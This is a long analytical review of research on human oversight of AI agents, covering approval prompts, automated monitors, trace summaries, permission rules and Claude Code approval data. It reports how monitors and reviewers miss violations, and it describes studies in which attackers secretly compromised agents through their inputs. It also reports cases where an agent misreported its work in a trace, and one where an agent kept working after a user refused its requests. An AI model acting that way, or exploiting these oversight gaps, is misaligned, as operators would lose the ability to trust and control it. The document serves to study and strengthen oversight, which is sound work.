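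The researchers tested the monitor with parts removed, and the results show why checking single actions isn't enough. The complete monitor detected 69 of 80 violations that depended on earlier steps. It detected 16 when it kept no record of how those steps added up. When it did not compare the action with the user's own instruction, it detected 30 and raised three times as many false alarms. A general list of sensitive actions is therefore a poor substitute for checking what the particular user has forbidden.

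The monitor also depends on complete records. When some were missing, it detected 51 of the 80 violations. Blocking every action with an incomplete history prevented most of the harm, but the agents then finished only 76.7% of harmless tasks. This would be a serious problem in a company where some tools do not log their actions.

The monitor's precision was 95.5% in a test where half of the cases were violations. If only one request in 100 broke an instruction, the same error rates would give a precision of about 18%. The monitor would still be useful, because a person could review its alerts instead of every request. But if it blocked requests automatically, it would stop between four and five harmless requests for every harmful one.

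### When people write their own rules

People who dislike constant prompts can set rules beforehand. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) tested whether this protects people better. The 113 participants, none of whom worked in the software industry, supervised a simulated assistant through a scripted day of email, travel and shopping. Of the assistant's 18 actions, 11 were necessary for the tasks and seven went beyond them, such as reading the user's bank transactions or buying a $25 airport lounge pass.

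One group of participants approved or refused all 18 actions. A second group decided only on the actions that a model had flagged as doubtful. A third group wrote four rules before the day began, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private information.

Participants who answered every prompt blocked 59.6% of the unnecessary actions, compared with 53.9% for those with the screening model and 39.6% for those who wrote their own rules. The difference between writing rules and answering every prompt was statistically significant, but the difference between writing rules and having the screening model was not significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

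The rules gave people poor protection because most rules postponed the decision. Participants chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, and when prompted, they approved two-thirds of the unnecessary actions. "Allow" rules automatically let through only 15 of the 148 unnecessary actions that went ahead. A "never" rule for private information would have blocked every unnecessary attempt to read bank data and messages without stopping any necessary action, but only ten of 35 people chose it.

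It is unclear why this group approved more at the prompts. Perhaps people who had just written rules felt already protected by them. Their prompts came only from categories they had set to "ask", so they were not a fair sample of all users. Yan also recruited extra participants for this group after random assignment ended. The original random sample had only 16 people in the group, but it showed a similar difference of 25 percentage points compared with answering every prompt.

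The screening model's results are relevant to the earlier calculation about letting people overrule an automatic reviewer. The model sent all seven unnecessary actions to the participants, who approved 46.1% of them, slightly more than the 40.3% that people approved when they saw all 18 actions. The participants refused the other 53.9%, a much higher share than the 13% implied by Anthropic's figures.

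Some approvals were reasonable. Most people let the assistant phone the airport to confirm a flight, which many users would welcome. But participants in the rules group also approved 24 of 56 prompts for unnecessary actions that they had earlier said the assistant should never take. Participants in all three groups still reported feeling in control, so a company that asks operators how well they control an agent may get reassuring answers from people who approve too much.

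Narrower rules might make it easier to commit to an answer. In *Options, Not Clicks*, Li, Khabra and colleagues (2026) offered 16 people standing permissions with limits, such as letting an agent search one project folder but not the rest of the computer. The participants granted these 3.5 times as often as unlimited ones, and 15 of the 16 preferred the system. The study shows that people will use narrower rules, but not that they will choose the right limits.

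### Approval by letting the agent continue

*Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025) showed 22 people recordings of OpenAI's web-browsing agent Operator using websites with manipulative designs, such as boxes ticked in advance. Letting the recording play meant approval, and skipping it meant disagreement. Approval therefore required no action, which is closer to the job of watching a live stream. The participants also did similar tasks without an agent.

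With the agent, people avoided ten of the 16 manipulative designs more often than they did alone, four equally often and two less often. Some of this improvement may be due to Operator, which the researchers chose because it had avoided more of these designs than the other agents they tested. Participants often stopped a task at the first unexpected step, so they could avoid a manipulation without recognising it.

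Participants also noticed manipulation less often with the agent, reporting none in 66% of cases compared with 59% without it. Several admitted they had looked only at the item the agent chose. Participants almost always examined an action when the agent asked for confirmation, but otherwise tended to accept what it did. This supports asking for confirmation of important actions instead of expecting an operator to watch and interrupt.

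People are even less likely to notice a problem when they have no reason to expect one. In *Are You Sure?* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026), 303 participants did realistic tasks, such as choosing a job candidate, with agents that the researchers had secretly compromised. Only 8.6% noticed an attack, and 2.7% identified it correctly. In some scenarios, specialists did worse than other participants. The experiment tested whether people became suspicious of an agent's help, so it is weak evidence of how they would answer an explicit request for approval.

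### How often requests were harmful

The experiments used very different proportions of harmful requests, which makes their approval rates hard to compare. For Yan's experiment, the table also counts actions as "harmful" if they merely went beyond the task.

| Experiment | Participants | Harmful requests | Harmful requests approved | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 1,053 testers | One per session | 86.4% | Not reported |
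| Browser game | Over 40,000 plays | About 34% | About 34% | No overall figure |
| Hossain and colleagues | 80 volunteers | 50% | 24.2% to 55.0%, depending on the display | 8.3% to 14.2% |
| Yan | 113 members of the public | 39% | 40.3% when people saw every action | 5.9% when people saw every action |

A live stream contains far fewer harmful requests. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives an illustrative snapshot of 10,000 actions by OpenAI's coding agent. An automatic reviewer checked the 720 that went beyond the sandbox and denied seven. Some of the seven may have been harmless, and the reviewer may have missed other harmful requests, but the proportion of harmful requests among the 720 was probably nearer to 1% than to 50%.

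People miss more targets when targets are rare, so the 24.2% from the best display is probably too optimistic for real work. Anthropic's design is closer to what an operator faces, because the dangerous prompt appears within a long run of ordinary ones. But it used only one kind of display, and nothing was at stake. None of these experiments tested a detailed display with rare harmful requests, the combination a company would need to know about.

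A rough calculation shows why the proportion matters. Suppose an operator receives 1,000 requests, ten of them harmful, and performs as well as the volunteers who saw the facts arranged around the consequence. The operator would refuse seven or eight harmful requests and about 140 harmless ones. At 33 seconds each, reviewing them all would take more than nine hours. People waiting for the results would complain about the wrong refusals, and the operator would probably start approving more requests, including harmful ones.

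## Experiments in which people look for errors in an agent's record or finished work

At an approval prompt, a person judges one action before it runs. People also check agents' work afterwards by reading the trace or inspecting the result. The agent isn't waiting for an answer at that point, but the reviewer has to find the error among many steps, and often no step breaks a rule. For example, an agent might guess a price or skip half of a web page, and a policy engine would still allow every step.

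### Reading a full trace

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies, each with 12 participants, of Magentic-UI, a Microsoft system in which an agent browses the web, runs code and handles files. All participants worked at a large technology company and had some experience with agents.

Magentic-UI shows a text trace on one side of the screen, with the task, the agent's plan, a description of each action and a summary of each group of actions. The other side shows the live browser and earlier screenshots. Clicking an icon beside an action opens the matching screenshot. A final answer appears at the end.

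In the first study, participants ran three tasks at once and could correct the agent as it worked. One of nine attempts to order a pizza went wrong, as did five of ten attempts to list tuna recipes. The third task was to work out how much a family would save on four aquarium visits by buying annual passes instead of day tickets, and ten of 12 attempts gave a wrong answer.

In six of the aquarium attempts, the agent could not find the youth price and estimated it. Three of the six participants noticed, but none of the three got the correct answer. The agent also assumed that the family lived outside Washington State, which affects the price. Only two people noticed this, one because Magentic-UI asked about it and the other because they happened to be watching at the right moment.

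The one failed pizza order shows a different weakness, an error in the trace itself. According to the trace, the agent had added three items to the cart, and the participant believed it, but the cart contained two. A policy engine's log would not have revealed the error, because it records that an action was allowed to run, not whether it worked.

Most of the errors with the recipes happened because the agent did not scroll down to the section on appetizers. An omission like this is particularly hard to find in a decision stream because the stream has no entry for something the agent didn't do.

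Participants found the trace long and repetitive, and several looked mainly at the final answer. One noticed that the agent had not used the aquarium's official website but said, "I'm just gonna trust it." The ten wrong answers therefore include problems that people overlooked and problems that they noticed but accepted or could not fix. The study had no comparison group, so it shows that people miss errors with a full trace, but not whether another display would be better.

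### Three ways to shorten the record

The second study tested three summaries. A flowchart showed the agent's main actions as boxes in order. A citation summary briefly explained the answer, with underlined phrases that opened screenshots. A specification listed the requirements for a correct answer, then the assumptions the agent had made, such as that a museum membership would not cover guests.

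Twelve people, eight of them from the first study, judged three finished answers with each summary. Two of the three answers were wrong. The full trace was always available beside the summary.

| Summary | Correct verdicts on wrong answers | Correct verdicts on right answers | Average time per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 39% | 92% | 6.5 minutes |
| Citation | 52% | 83% | 6.5 minutes |
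| Specification | 65% | 100% | 8.7 minutes |

People who accepted a wrong answer often said that the agent's steps had seemed reasonable. This is a particular danger with a flowchart, which might show a sensible plan (visit the aquarium's website, collect the prices, calculate the saving) but leave out that the agent guessed one of the prices.

The specification had the best results but took participants over two minutes longer per answer. They spent some of the extra time reading the full trace, which the specification was meant to shorten. They consulted the trace more often with the specification because its checklist did not show how the agent had reached its answer.

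These differences are only a rough guide because each summary had its own three tasks, and some tasks may have been easier. The researchers also wrote the summaries by hand and deliberately copied the agent's mistakes into them. If the agent wrongly claimed in the trace to have met a requirement, they marked it as met in the specification. A real summary could add further mistakes.

### A checklist that made people more confident

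For the final study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues combined the specification with the full trace. Each requirement had a green tick, a yellow question mark or a red cross, and clicking an icon beside it opened the relevant passage and screenshot. Twelve new participants each judged four answers with this display and four with a version of the original display. Half of the answers in each set were wrong, and participants had about five minutes per answer.

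The counts in this table follow from the averages in the paper:

| | Original display | New display |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers caught | 13 of 24 | 13 of 24 |
| Right answers accepted | 22 of 24 | 24 of 24 |
| Average time to catch a wrong answer | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Average confidence after missing a wrong answer | 3.6 out of 7 | 4.8 out of 7 |

The paper reports such differences as Hedges' *g*, so that results measured in different units can be compared. It is the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how much individual results vary, with a correction for small samples. For confidence after a miss, the averages differ by 1.18 points and the standard deviation is about 1.35 points, which gives 0.88 before the correction and about 0.85 after it. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one.

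People who caught an error did so 41 seconds faster with the new display (*g* = −0.65). Overall accuracy hardly changed (*g* = 0.18), and the slight improvement came entirely from people rejecting fewer right answers. They caught exactly as many wrong answers as before, but when they missed one, they were more confident that the agent had been correct (*g* = 0.85).

With so few people, neither the time saving nor the rise in confidence is certain. The 95% confidence interval for the time saving runs from −1.54 to 0.12, so there may have been no saving. That interval covers only the errors people caught. Across all answers, the average saving was 12 seconds. The interval for the rise in confidence runs from 0.01 to 1.88, which barely excludes zero. Its calculation also treats the 22 misses as independent, even though the same 12 people made them.

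Still, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues plausibly suspect that the extra confidence came from the green ticks, which were prominent and sometimes wrong. A column of "allow" verdicts on a dashboard could have a similar effect, particularly if an operator takes "allow" to mean that somebody has checked the action and found it harmless.

The study may also have made the two displays look more alike than they would be in everyday use. Participants could use a browser freely, and many redid the task themselves. Several said they would not do this in ordinary life, especially when little was at stake. They would then rely more on the display and be more affected by its mistakes.

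### Code that passes its checks

Software can run automatic checks on an agent's finished work and show a person only the failures. *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens to the errors that such checks miss. The study gave 36 people six short programming tasks each. A coding agent wrote the code, and participants had to get it through a set of checks before handing it in.

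The agent's code was correct in two of the six tasks. In another two, it failed the checks, and a comment pointed out the problem. In the remaining two, the code had a silent defect, meaning it was wrong but passed the checks. Participants knew that the checks covered only basic functions and did not guarantee correct code.

Participants found and fixed 28 of 71 silent defects, or 39% (one result was missing). In one task, the code had to add up each gym member's charges and subtract refunds, but the agent's version ignored the refunds. Rerunning the supplied example would not reveal the error, but entering a charge and an equal refund would, because the total should be zero.

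The researchers traced how far each review got:

| Where the review ended | Silent defects |
|---|---|
| Ran only the required checks | 6 |
| Made only general checks, such as asking the agent to "check" the code | 23 |
| Tested a plausible risk unrelated to the defect | 5 |
| Produced evidence of the defect but did not recognise it | 5 |
| Recognised the defect but did not fix it | 4 |
| Fixed the defect after a relevant test or question | 26 |
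| Fixed the defect by reading and editing the code | 2 |

Participants did something beyond the required checks in 65 of the 71 cases. Most misses happened because the checks people made could not have exposed the problem, not because they skipped the review. A company that records only that an operator opened a trace or ran a test will count many of these reviews as careful.

More skilled programmers fixed more of the silent defects. Beginners fixed 17%, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, although there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference. This suggests that the person reviewing an agent's work should know the subject, and that experience with agents is a poor substitute for that knowledge.

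Participants also improved during the session, catching 10 of 36 silent defects in the first half and 18 of 35 in the second. They were no more likely to make additional checks, but the checks were better aimed. Between the halves, they saw the results of their first three tasks, and one participant said that an unexpected failure had made them suspect a trap. Practice may explain part of the improvement. If the feedback helped, that is a reason to tell operators which planted errors they missed, as airports do with screeners, since reviewers may never learn about the errors they miss in normal work.

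### When a success follows a failure

A visible failure can remind people that an agent makes mistakes. In Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment, participants resolved 12 of 24 silent defects that came immediately after a visible failure. When one correct task came between the failure and the silent defect, they resolved 1 of 11.

This matters for displays that show only failures. A denial might make an operator suspicious enough to catch the agent's next mistake, but a denial filter hides that mistake if the policy engine allows the action. By the time the operator looks at the full stream, the agent may have completed several ordinary actions and the suspicion may have faded. When the filtered list is empty, no new failure prompts the operator to look more closely.

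In the invoice example, a harmless edit also came between the denial and the harmful upload. An operator who became more alert after the denial might have relaxed after the edit. The comparison is loose because the edit came 13 seconds after the denial, while participants in the experiment spent minutes on each task.

The evidence for such a rapid decline is also thin. The 11 results come from six people, and the 24 from 12 people. The tasks varied in difficulty, with participants resolving nine of 12 silent defects in the easiest task and one of 12 in the hardest. The difference remained after the researchers adjusted for difficulty, but they call it only suggestive.

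Across the whole experiment, participants resolved 39% of silent defects that came before the visible failure in the same half of the session and 40% of those that came after it. The 40% corresponds to 14 of 35, but the counts for the two groups, 12 of 24 and one of 11, add up to 13 of 35. The paper does not explain the discrepancy. The smaller group has so few defects that one more success would double its rate from 9% to 18%.

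A company could test the idea by showing an operator the agent's first few actions after every denial, including the allowed ones. It could plant errors at different distances from the denial and see how many the operator catches.

### Following an agent through a manipulative website

In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents*, the study with 22 people and recordings of OpenAI's Operator, how much supervising an agent helped people avoid manipulation depended on the kind of manipulation. People avoided harmful pre-selected settings 33% of the time when working alone and 80% when supervising the agent. For confusingly worded questions, the rates were 45% and 82%.

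When a website made optional registration look compulsory, participants avoided the manipulation 40% of the time alone and 25% with the agent. They often regarded registration as normal, so an agent filling in the form gave them little reason to object. When a website disguised important information as irrelevant, participants usually missed it, avoiding the manipulation 20% of the time alone and 33% with the agent. Only about 11 people faced each manipulation in each condition, so one person's choice could shift a rate by nine percentage points.

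The recording showed the agent's written plan on one side of a split screen and its actions on the other. Eight participants said they switched back and forth between the two and often missed actions as the screen changed. Thirteen had to guess why the agent did something, and one wondered whether the agent had picked a product because it was the cheapest.

Adding the agent's reasoning would answer such questions, but it would also give people more to read at the same speed, and the errors might still not be obvious. When the researchers tested agents without human supervision, two models mentioned a box that was ticked by default and would share the user's information. Both left it ticked, and one explained that it was "already checked, so I don't need to interact with that one". In a different task, one of these two models noticed a duplicate item in the shopping cart and went on to the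 checkout. The errors were in the record in plain words, but they sounded like routine remarks, so a person skimming the text could easily miss them.

People were better than agents at acting on some of these problems. Of the participants working alone, 70% noticed and corrected the extra item in the cart. A person who knows what they meant to buy can check the cart in a second or two. An operator supervising someone else's agent may not know what the user wanted, so a dashboard needs to show the original instruction beside the result.

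### Results from a compromised agent

Errors are even harder to spot when someone who wants them to go unnoticed has shaped the agent's work. In Li and colleagues' study of 303 people, attackers fed the agent instructions or false information through the material and tools it used. The agent then returned work that looked plausible, such as a biased ranking of job candidates. After three tasks, participants answered questions about whether anything had seemed unusual.

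Among participants who saw only a general warning at the start, 8.6% noticed something and 2.7% identified the attack. With a reminder beside every response, 20% noticed something. With an alert that interrupted the task when the agent's output was suspicious, 25% noticed something and 17.2% identified the attack.

The paper is inconsistent about what these percentages measure. The text describes three groups of about 100 people, but the tables give groups of 183, 60 and 60. One table also lists 85 of the 303 participants, or 28%, as having noticed an attack, which is higher than any of the three percentages. The percentages probably refer to single tasks and the 85 to people who noticed something in at least one of their three tasks, but most people noticed nothing by either measure.

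The alert helped most when people could easily check the result. For a cover letter, the share of people who noticed something rose from 6.3% with the opening warning to 40% with the alert. For a web search it rose from 9.8% to 50%, but for a comparison of travel options only from 7.9% to 15%. An alert telling people to check a result is of little use if they have to redo the agent's work to do so. Showing them the two prices that differ, or the file that the agent was about to send, would be more useful.

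These gains may be larger than a company would see. Every task contained an attack, so the alert never interrupted a person over harmless work, whereas most alerts in a company probably would. The study also counted "unsure" as noticing, and an alert could lead someone to answer "unsure" without having seen anything wrong.

In the group with only the opening warning, technical specialists noticed attacks slightly less often than other participants (6.8% compared with 9.6%). Li and colleagues suggest that specialists judged the quality of the agent's work and did not question the process behind it. The difference is small enough that it could be due to chance. It also does not contradict the finding that skilled programmers catch more coding defects, because those programmers knew that the checks were incomplete and had a reason to test the code.

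### Why a confident verdict says little

These experiments suggest that many missed errors would go uncaught if operators rated their confidence in each review and a company sent only the doubtful ones to a second person. In the coding study, participants failed to resolve 43 silent defects, and 34 of these had a confidence rating of 4 or 5 out of 5. Average confidence stayed between 3.8 and 4.5 for all six tasks, although the share of defects that participants resolved ranged from 8% to 75%.

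Confidence stated beforehand was no better a guide in the compromised-agent study. Participants who were highly confident they could spot problems noticed attacks in 8.0% of cases, compared with 8.9% for the rest. Warnings can even increase misplaced trust. Participants who received reminders or alerts but still missed the attack often reported trusting the agent more afterwards, and some took the alerts as a sign that the system was protecting them.

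The time people spent was more informative. In the coding study, participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on silent defects they resolved and 5.8 minutes on those they missed. Some of the extra time presumably went on fixing the defects, so slow work doesn't prove that a review was good. But a company should be suspicious of an operator who approves complicated work very quickly.

Counting clicks or keystrokes would be a worse measure. Participants who resolved a defect spent 62% of the task without typing, compared with 43% for those who missed it, perhaps because they were reading or thinking. Heart rate and breathing did not distinguish the two groups, and eye movements did not do so reliably.

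Participants' ratings of their own thoroughness were somewhat useful, but only when compared with the same person's usual rating. Participants rated their thoroughness at 4.1 out of 5 for defects they resolved and 3.5 for those they missed. Someone who always reported being thorough was not necessarily more careful than someone who gave lower ratings.

### What careful review would cost

Mitchell and colleagues argue that people need to supervise agents as they work, because reviewing outputs alone does not reliably catch agents' errors. The coding and compromised-agent studies support the claim about reviewing outputs. The experiments offer less support for supervising agents as they work, because people who watched an agent on manipulative websites also missed problems, and the full trace in Magentic-UI did not prevent wrong answers.

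Reading every trace would also take more time than one operator has. With Magentic-UI's original display, judging an answer took an average of 233 seconds. At that rate, reviewing all 200 sessions in the hypothetical shift would take nearly 13 hours. The new display would cut about 40 minutes from that total. At the accuracy measured in that study, the operator would still miss nearly half of the wrong results.

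Errors would also be rarer in real use than in these experiments, and so easier to miss. Half of the answers in the last Magentic-UI study were wrong, a third of the coding tasks contained a silent defect, and every task in the compromised-agent study included an attack.

*Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) criticises oversight research for relying mostly on artificial checking tasks or purely conceptual arguments. None of the experiments in this section tested an operator watching many agents for a full shift. The closest was the first Magentic-UI study, in which each person ran three tasks at once as part of a one-hour session.

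## What people do with approval prompts at work

Developers who use coding agents on their own projects approve nearly all of the agents' permission requests. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, published in March 2026, users accept 93% of Claude Code's permission prompts. In August 2026, Anthropic gave the figure as 97%. But users reject 39% of the plans the agent presents for approval.

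Anthropic reports that Claude Code users spend an average of 20 hours a week in the tool, and says elsewhere that approval prompts can require dozens or hundreds of security decisions a day. At an approval rate of 97%, someone who answers 100 prompts a day would refuse three.

### What a 97% approval rate can mean

Anthropic suspects that many users approve prompts by reflex, although it accepts that most prompts probably concern safe commands. The approval rate alone can't show whether they do. If 99% of requests are harmless, a perfect reviewer would approve 99% of them, which is more than real users approve.

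Suppose four people each answer the same 1,000 prompts, ten of them harmful:

| Reviewer | Harmful requests refused | Harmless requests refused | Approval rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Makes no mistakes | 10 | 0 | 99% |
| Catches all harm but is overcautious | 10 | 20 | 97% |
| Refuses 30 requests at random | 0.3 on average | 29.7 on average | 97% |
| Approves everything | 0 | 0 | 100% |

The second reviewer prevents all of the harm and the third almost none, even though they have the same approval rate. Refusals in practice are even harder to interpret, because people also refuse harmless commands when they would prefer a different approach.

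Anthropic has not said what share of Claude Code's approval prompts are for harmful actions. The closest figure comes from Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), which used a model to classify about a million tool calls made through the company's API. Only 0.8% appeared to be irreversible. Irreversible actions are not necessarily harmful, and the actions that trigger prompts are probably riskier than average, because Claude Code lets agents do some of the safest things, such as reading project files, without a prompt.

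The increase from 93% to 97% could mean that users became less careful, that the agent made fewer bad requests, or both. Anthropic doesn't say whether it calculated the two figures the same way.

The rejected plans show that users don't agree to everything the agent proposes. But a plan contains more to disagree with than a single command, and rejecting it is probably a normal way to ask for changes. So the 39% doesn't mean that careful users would refuse 39% of commands.

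Anthropic could learn more from data it probably already has. Response times would show whether people slow down for unfamiliar commands, and approval rates by command type would show whether they refuse deletions more often than test runs. If users often undid an action soon after approving it, that would suggest they had not understood the request.

None of these measures is conclusive. The most direct test would be to plant dangerous prompts, as Anthropic did with its 1,053 testers, but among people working on their own projects.

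Outside researchers might eventually check Anthropic's figures. In a pilot, the company let three research groups study aggregated data from Claude conversations and publish their findings, even if they were inconvenient for Anthropic. None of the projects Anthropic describes is about approval prompts.

### Rules and settings that remove the prompts

The approval rate covers only the prompts that appear, and many users have set rules so that fewer appear. As of June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written an allow rule for shell commands, the text commands that control a computer. Anthropic says this share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks.

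Many of these rules are very broad. Anthropic reports that 5% of users allow any shell command, and another 43% allow any command that starts an interpreter (a program that runs code in a language such as Python). If both figures are shares of all active command-line users, as its wording suggests, nearly everyone who wrote a rule wrote a broad one.

A rule that allows an interpreter permits more than it appears to. A user who is tired of approving the invoice tests might allow every command that begins with `python`. The agent could then write and run a Python script that uploads customers' addresses without a prompt. Anthropic considers such rules essentially equivalent to allowing every shell command.

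In the study by Li and colleagues, 13 of the 16 people said they used "Always Allow" to create standing permissions just to get rid of prompts, and only three said they read prompts carefully. The sample is tiny, but it suggests that a company shouldn't assume somebody thought carefully about each allow rule.

Users can also turn the prompts off completely. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start with permission checks bypassed, and 62% of users have either used this mode or chosen "don't ask again" for a shell command. Bypassing the checks can be reasonable if the agent runs on a disposable machine with nothing valuable on it. Anthropic doesn't say how many of these sessions ran on such a machine.

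A sandbox can reduce prompts while still limiting the damage an agent can do. According to Wang and colleagues, Anthropic reports that automatically approving commands inside a sandbox cuts Claude Code's prompts by 84%. The remaining prompts would deserve more attention. If a sandbox removed 840 of the 1,000 prompts in the example but none of the ten harmful ones, about 6% of the remaining 160 would be harmful. A reviewer who caught all ten would approve only about 94% of them, so a 97% approval rate would mean some harmful requests had got through.

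### Whether experienced users watch instead

Anthropic's autonomy study offers a more favourable explanation for the disappearing prompts. It suggests that experienced users stop approving each action and instead step in when something goes wrong.

The study examined Claude Code users who had signed up after 19 September 2025. People with fewer than 50 sessions approved every action automatically in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, this had risen to over 40%. More experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in around 9% of turns, compared with 5% for users with about ten sessions. A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it stops.

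This is evidence against experienced users simply no longer paying attention, but much weaker evidence that they catch harmful actions. Anthropic had a model sort a sample of 500,000 interruptions by reason, and the most common reason was to supply missing technical context or corrections (32%). In another 17%, the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Other users had received enough help, wanted to do the next step themselves or had changed their minds about the task. None of the published categories is specifically about preventing damage, although some of the corrections may have prevented it.

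Interruptions could also rise without anybody watching more closely. Some of the increase may come from users who used to correct the agent by refusing a prompt and, having turned prompts off, now have to interrupt it. Turns probably also last longer when the agent doesn't stop for approval, so each one is more likely to be interrupted. A user who interrupts at random about once an hour will interrupt roughly 2% of one-minute turns but 8% of five-minute turns.

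Anthropic acknowledges that experienced users may attempt harder tasks, which need more human input, and that the product started new users on manual approval by default at the time. The most experienced users were also unusually active, since reaching 750 sessions in the five months between the earliest sign-up date and the study's publication took about five sessions a day. These users may have preferred to work this way from the beginning.

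The published averages don't show whether the people who turned off prompts also interrupted more. A better test would compare interruptions in sessions with and without automatic approval.

Anthropic also found less human involvement in more complex tasks. On its API, 87% of tool calls for the simplest tasks had some human involvement, compared with 67% for highly complex ones. The model that classified the calls sometimes wrongly labeled them as having human involvement, so the true shares are probably lower. Anthropic's explanation is that approving each step becomes impractical when there are many steps.

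The agent can compensate by asking for help. On complex tasks, Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more often than people interrupted it. But the agent has to recognise that it is unsure. In the invoice example, an agent that considered the upload a routine debugging step would have no reason to ask.

*From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 203 developers who use coding agents, provides a partial check on Anthropic's explanation. Fifty-seven percent said they watched the agent's output and intervened when needed. Their reasons for intervening resembled those in Anthropic's data. Sixty-five percent had intervened because the agent misunderstood the task or went in the wrong direction, but only 34% because it was about to run a risky or destructive command.

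Wu and colleagues found no significant relationship between how much freedom developers gave agents and their use of safeguards in any of the 110 combinations of development activity and safeguard they tested. If experienced users were replacing approval with other forms of control, developers who gave agents more freedom might also have used more safeguards. These developers also tended to approve requests without close review more often. They may have compensated by watching the running agent more attentively, which the survey didn't measure.

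Anthropic concludes that regulations should not require a person to approve every action. The approval figures partly support this view, but the autonomy study doesn't show that watching and interrupting prevents more harm than approving each action. Anthropic also sells an agent that is more useful when it can work longer without stopping.

### What users say about reading prompts

In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 64% of developers said they often approved at least one of seven types of action without close review. The share for each type ranged from 21% for reading passwords and other sensitive files to 36% for using the internet, outside services or connected tools, the type that includes the invoice agent's upload.

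Developers who carefully reviewed the agent's code were not much more careful with its actions. Among those who closely checked most or all of the code, 61% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 67% of the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Code review can't make up for this, because some actions, such as uploading an error log, leave no trace in the finished code.

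Knowing about the risks didn't seem to help either. Of the developers who had heard of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved some actions without close review, compared with 43% of those who reported no such problem. The difference remained after the researchers adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. A company shouldn't expect a presentation about past accidents to solve the problem, though these results don't show that learning about incidents makes people careless.

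These are volunteers' answers, not records of what they did. Wu and colleagues discarded 380 of 583 submissions, 251 of them because people finished too quickly.

Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered questions about permissions. People could choose more than one answer, and about 48% said they read requests carefully, 34% said they skimmed them and 21% said they approved them by default. A third said they had become less careful over time.

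In the same survey, 70% said they paid close attention to permissions. That is hard to reconcile with the 48% who said they read requests carefully, and it shows how much the answers depend on the question's wording.

About 77% of people also reported looking more carefully at requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges, and 64% at unexpected ones. Selective attention could be a sensible way to handle hundreds of prompts, and it would produce a high approval rate without much carelessness. But it works only when dangerous requests look unusual, and people can stop checking when they face a deadline. One interviewee said that with three hours to deliver something, "I'm not going to read anything."

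Salerno and colleagues warn against treating repeated approvals as a lasting preference. Software that learned from a tired user's clicks would create a rule allowing actions the user may have approved only out of fatigue.

Refusals can be ambiguous too. One interviewee refused several requests from an agent that was debugging. The agent eventually stopped asking but kept working, and the interviewee couldn't tell whether its new method respected the refusals. "Deny" might mean that the agent should not open one password file, or that it should avoid any method that needs the password. Salerno and colleagues recommend that products let users specify which they mean.

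### Planning beforehand and checking afterwards

Developers also do much of their oversight outside the prompts. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Microsoft researchers interviewed 17 experienced developers, 12 of them from Microsoft, in July and August 2025. In interviews of about an hour, they asked what the developers did before, during and after an agent's work, then grouped the answers into themes.

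The study found four kinds of oversight. Some developers set limits before starting, such as a list of things the agent must never delete, while others kept the default settings. Many planned the work with the agent and divided it into small pieces that they could test separately. Developers also reviewed finished work, and they discussed this more than anything else.

The fourth kind, watching the agent while it worked, was rare. Most participants never actively looked at the agent's reasoning, and those who checked its steps usually only glanced at them. The researchers suspect this was because the tasks were small and finished quickly. Stepping in was also of limited use. One developer said a redirected agent didn't get back on track, so they had to stop it, change the instructions and start again.

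This doesn't fit well with the idea that experienced users become attentive monitors. But the interviews are from 2025, and agents now work for longer. In the 2026 survey by Salerno and colleagues, 69% of respondents said they interrupted, redirected or stopped agents when necessary, and 40% said they let agents run with little active monitoring. Some respondents evidently do both, perhaps depending on the task.

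The developers in the interviews also took shortcuts when they reviewed finished work. Mitchell and colleagues also describe two of these, relying on the agent's plan and relying on passing tests. People who rely on the plan have good reason to examine it closely, which could partly explain why Claude Code users reject so many plans. But a person who approves a good plan and ignores the actions won't notice if the agent departs from it.

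Some developers recognised that relying on tests works only if the tests are good, and one proposed that people review only the tests and never the code. The silent defects in the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues suggest that this would be risky unless the tests were very thorough.

Developers also skimmed lists of changes for anything odd. One asked the agent to draw a diagram of how data moved through the code. Such a diagram can make a large change easier to understand, but it relies on the agent to describe its own work correctly.

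The last shortcut was to trust the agent in areas the developer did not know well. One developer read every line of a feature written in a programming language they had not known a month earlier, decided it "looked legit", and released it. Another gave two agents the same task and felt more confident when they agreed. Agreement is some evidence that an answer is right, but two agents can make the same mistake, particularly if they rely on the same faulty document.

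The researchers regard these shortcuts as necessary adaptations rather than laziness. That seems fair, since nobody can read everything an agent produces. The interviews can't show how often the shortcuts fail, because the researchers didn't check the developers' work.

### When agents damage files

Public complaints show what can happen when approval fails. In *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026) collected 290 reports from February 2024 to March 2026 in which agents misused files or could have done so. Most came from users' fault reports on GitHub, and the rest from social media, forums, blogs and a public database of security flaws. The reports included 158 incidents with confirmed harm, 49 demonstrated attacks and 83 weaknesses not shown to have caused harm.

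The researchers labelled 100 reports by hand, had an agent label all 290, and then reviewed its work. User review contributed to 105 of the 290 reports. In 80 of these, the user had approved actions automatically, and in 31 the prompt gave too little information. Six reports involved both. Faults in the model or the surrounding software also contributed to many of the 105.

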